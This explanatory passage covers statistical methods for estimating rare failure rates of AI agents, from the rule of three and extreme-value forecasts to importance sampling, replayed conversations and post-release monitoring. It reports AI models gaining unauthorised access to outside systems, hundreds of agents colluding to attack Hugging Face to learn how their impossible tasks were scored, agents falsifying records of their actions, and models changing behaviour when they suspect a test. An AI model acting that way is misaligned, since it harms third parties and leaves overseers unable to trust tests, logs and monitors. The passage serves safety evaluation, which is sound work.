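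Pan and colleagues warn that evidence may no longer be valid after a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. Richard and colleagues add that an agent that keeps memories between sessions isn't the same agent from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

Finally, the bound assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects each one with probability d, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d), so a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard a complete search can be. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The agents it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then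 filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Calculating a failure rate from the four incidents requires knowing how many runs had an opportunity to cause one. The total of 481 million transcripts is the wrong denominator because the collection was intentionally broad and many of those runs had no such opportunity. The search found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it misses few incidents, because a search with only a 50% chance of detecting each incident would find all four about 6% of the time.

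### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. One answer to a query shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. The researchers instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query can have a chance of 1 in 10,000 without ever producing a bad answer in the test. The forecast has four steps:

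1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with at least this score) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a line here.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the likely score of the riskiest query among n.

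On this line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a reduction of one third. Repeating that reduction for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

| Queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
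|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment, they varied the instructions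 given to an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to decide what to investigate, but a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that users don't adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If results on common inputs reveal little about results on the rare kind, no forecast based on the common inputs can predict them. To reduce the remaining error, the paper proposes training the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast.

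In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the model's token probabilities. But an agent can reach a harmful outcome through countless trajectories, so the tester has to run it repeatedly. Measuring probabilities around 1 in 1,000 on each of 1,000 tasks would take well over a million runs. Asking the model multiple-choice questions about an action takes less compute, but its answers can differ from what it does in a task, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.

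### Making rare failures more common

Testers often search for inputs that make a model fail. This can reveal a problem worth fixing, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. The search may find a failure that would never happen in practice, or miss a common one.

Importance sampling is a way to get a probability from deliberately provoked failures. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often and gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

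estimated rate = (1 / N) × sum over failures of P(output) / Q(output)

Here N is the number of samples, P is the probability of the output under the original model, and Q is its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this approach and gives agents as a reason for it. If a billion people ran agents continuously, even a failure probability of one in a billion could produce many failures.

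The same paper warns about altered models that rarely fail in some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, A and B, each with probability 1 in 100,000. The altered model produces A in 10% of samples but B only once in 10 million. In 1,000 samples, the tester sees about 100 cases of A, each with a weight of 0.0001, and estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. That is half the true rate, and the tester can't detect the error from the samples. If B appears once, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to 10%.

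For an agent, P and Q are products over every token of every call. Small differences between the two models multiply over a long run, so the weights can become extremely uneven. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They periodically shift effort towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. In the usual form of this technique, one such partial output with a weight of 1/100 becomes two copies with a weight of 1/200 each, so the extra sampling doesn't bias the estimate. Copying an agent's run partway through would also require copying its environment, including its files, databases and simulated customers.

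Another approach, subset simulation, splits a rare event into stages. If a severe failure requires five stages, and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred, its probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A tester can estimate each stage's probability with a few hundred runs, provided the runs can start from the previous stage. *SCARCE* builds on this idea. Many of these techniques have a long history in other fields, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from statistical physics and computational chemistry. So far, this research has mostly estimated the probabilities of a model's outputs, which is easier than estimating those of an agent's actions over a whole run.

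### Replaying real conversations

A tester can make the inputs more realistic by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model before release by having it continue the beginnings of past conversations. The shop could take last month's refund conversations, cut each one off just before the agent's reply, and have the new agent answer.

Such a test includes odd requests that a tester wouldn't think of, but only those that customers have already made. The paper lists new applications, new tools, world events and seasonal changes among the reasons future use may differ. A more capable model may also attract different work. The best predictions came from the developer's private data. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, was a substantially weaker substitute, so prediction is harder for outside evaluators than for developers.

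The rule of three still applies to replays. If 10,000 of them contain no severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The paper recommends investing in other methods for very rare risks. With agents, a replay also becomes artificial once the new agent acts differently, because the recorded customer was responding to the old one. The tester then has to simulate the customer and the tools, or stop after a single call.

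### Agents that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects one. If a is the share of test runs in which it does, then

failure rate in the test = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not)

In actual use, an agent probably suspects a test much less often, so its failure rate without that suspicion matters more. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs and never fails. Only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. With no failures in those 40 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000.

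This problem affects Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless tentatively agrees, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the risk from misalignment remains low.

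A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better, but it may also act more freely. Mythos 5 often had invalid grounds for that suspicion, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could take the same harmful actions outside a test. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is harder to interpret. Running the same scenarios in versions that look more and less like tests, then comparing failure rates, could help show how suspicion affects behaviour.

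### Conduct that arose between agents

Some harmful conduct requires several agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents involved had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were looking for a way to pass anyway, and mainly hoped that the attack would reveal how the scoring worked.

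The agents divided up the work, and some risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others. METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have shown that it would look for a way to cheat, but not how it would respond to hundreds of others already doing the same, unless the tester had thought to simulate them.

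According to Redwood Research's edition of the same report, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. They realised that the attack was outside their task, but believed it would help the group. Because such decisions are far from independent, 10,000 clean runs by agents that can influence each other may count as little more than one clean run by a group when applying the rule of three. A tester who wants an upper bound on how often this happens has to repeat the whole evaluation many times.

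The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its actions, though only on a small scale. A grader that trusts such a record can miss a failure even if it reads every line.

### Monitoring after release

After release, an agent works with real customers, real tools and other companies' agents, in far greater numbers than any test could include. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and stop some of them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that the system can block a harmful action in time.

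Monitoring can also measure exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work, which incident reports usually omit. Pan and colleagues want operators to record it because it is the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. If the shop's monitor detects 90% of severe failures and finds none in a million runs, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 3.3 in a million. The same data can improve forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using it to predict how long a deployment can continue at low risk.

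False alarms limit what a monitor can do when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a million runs contain a severe failure, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Staff must review about 1,009 alarms to find nine failures, and failures the monitor misses don't appear in the count. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

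Monitoring also provides evidence only after the agent has had the chance to do harm. A gradual release exposes fewer people but doesn't remove this problem. If the first n runs are clean, then by the rule of three there could still be about three failures in the next n runs and about 30 in the next 10n. The shop could therefore double the number of customers at each stage and stop at the first severe failure. That plan is reasonable if the shop can afford a few such failures, but not if the first one could bankrupt it.

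To prevent that kind of harm, the shop needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Richard and colleagues say testing can still support some narrower claims, including claims about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. A refund tool that rejects any payment above $200, and any second payment in the same conversation, would prevent a single run from costing $50,000. The tool is ordinary code, so the shop can test it before the first customer writes in.
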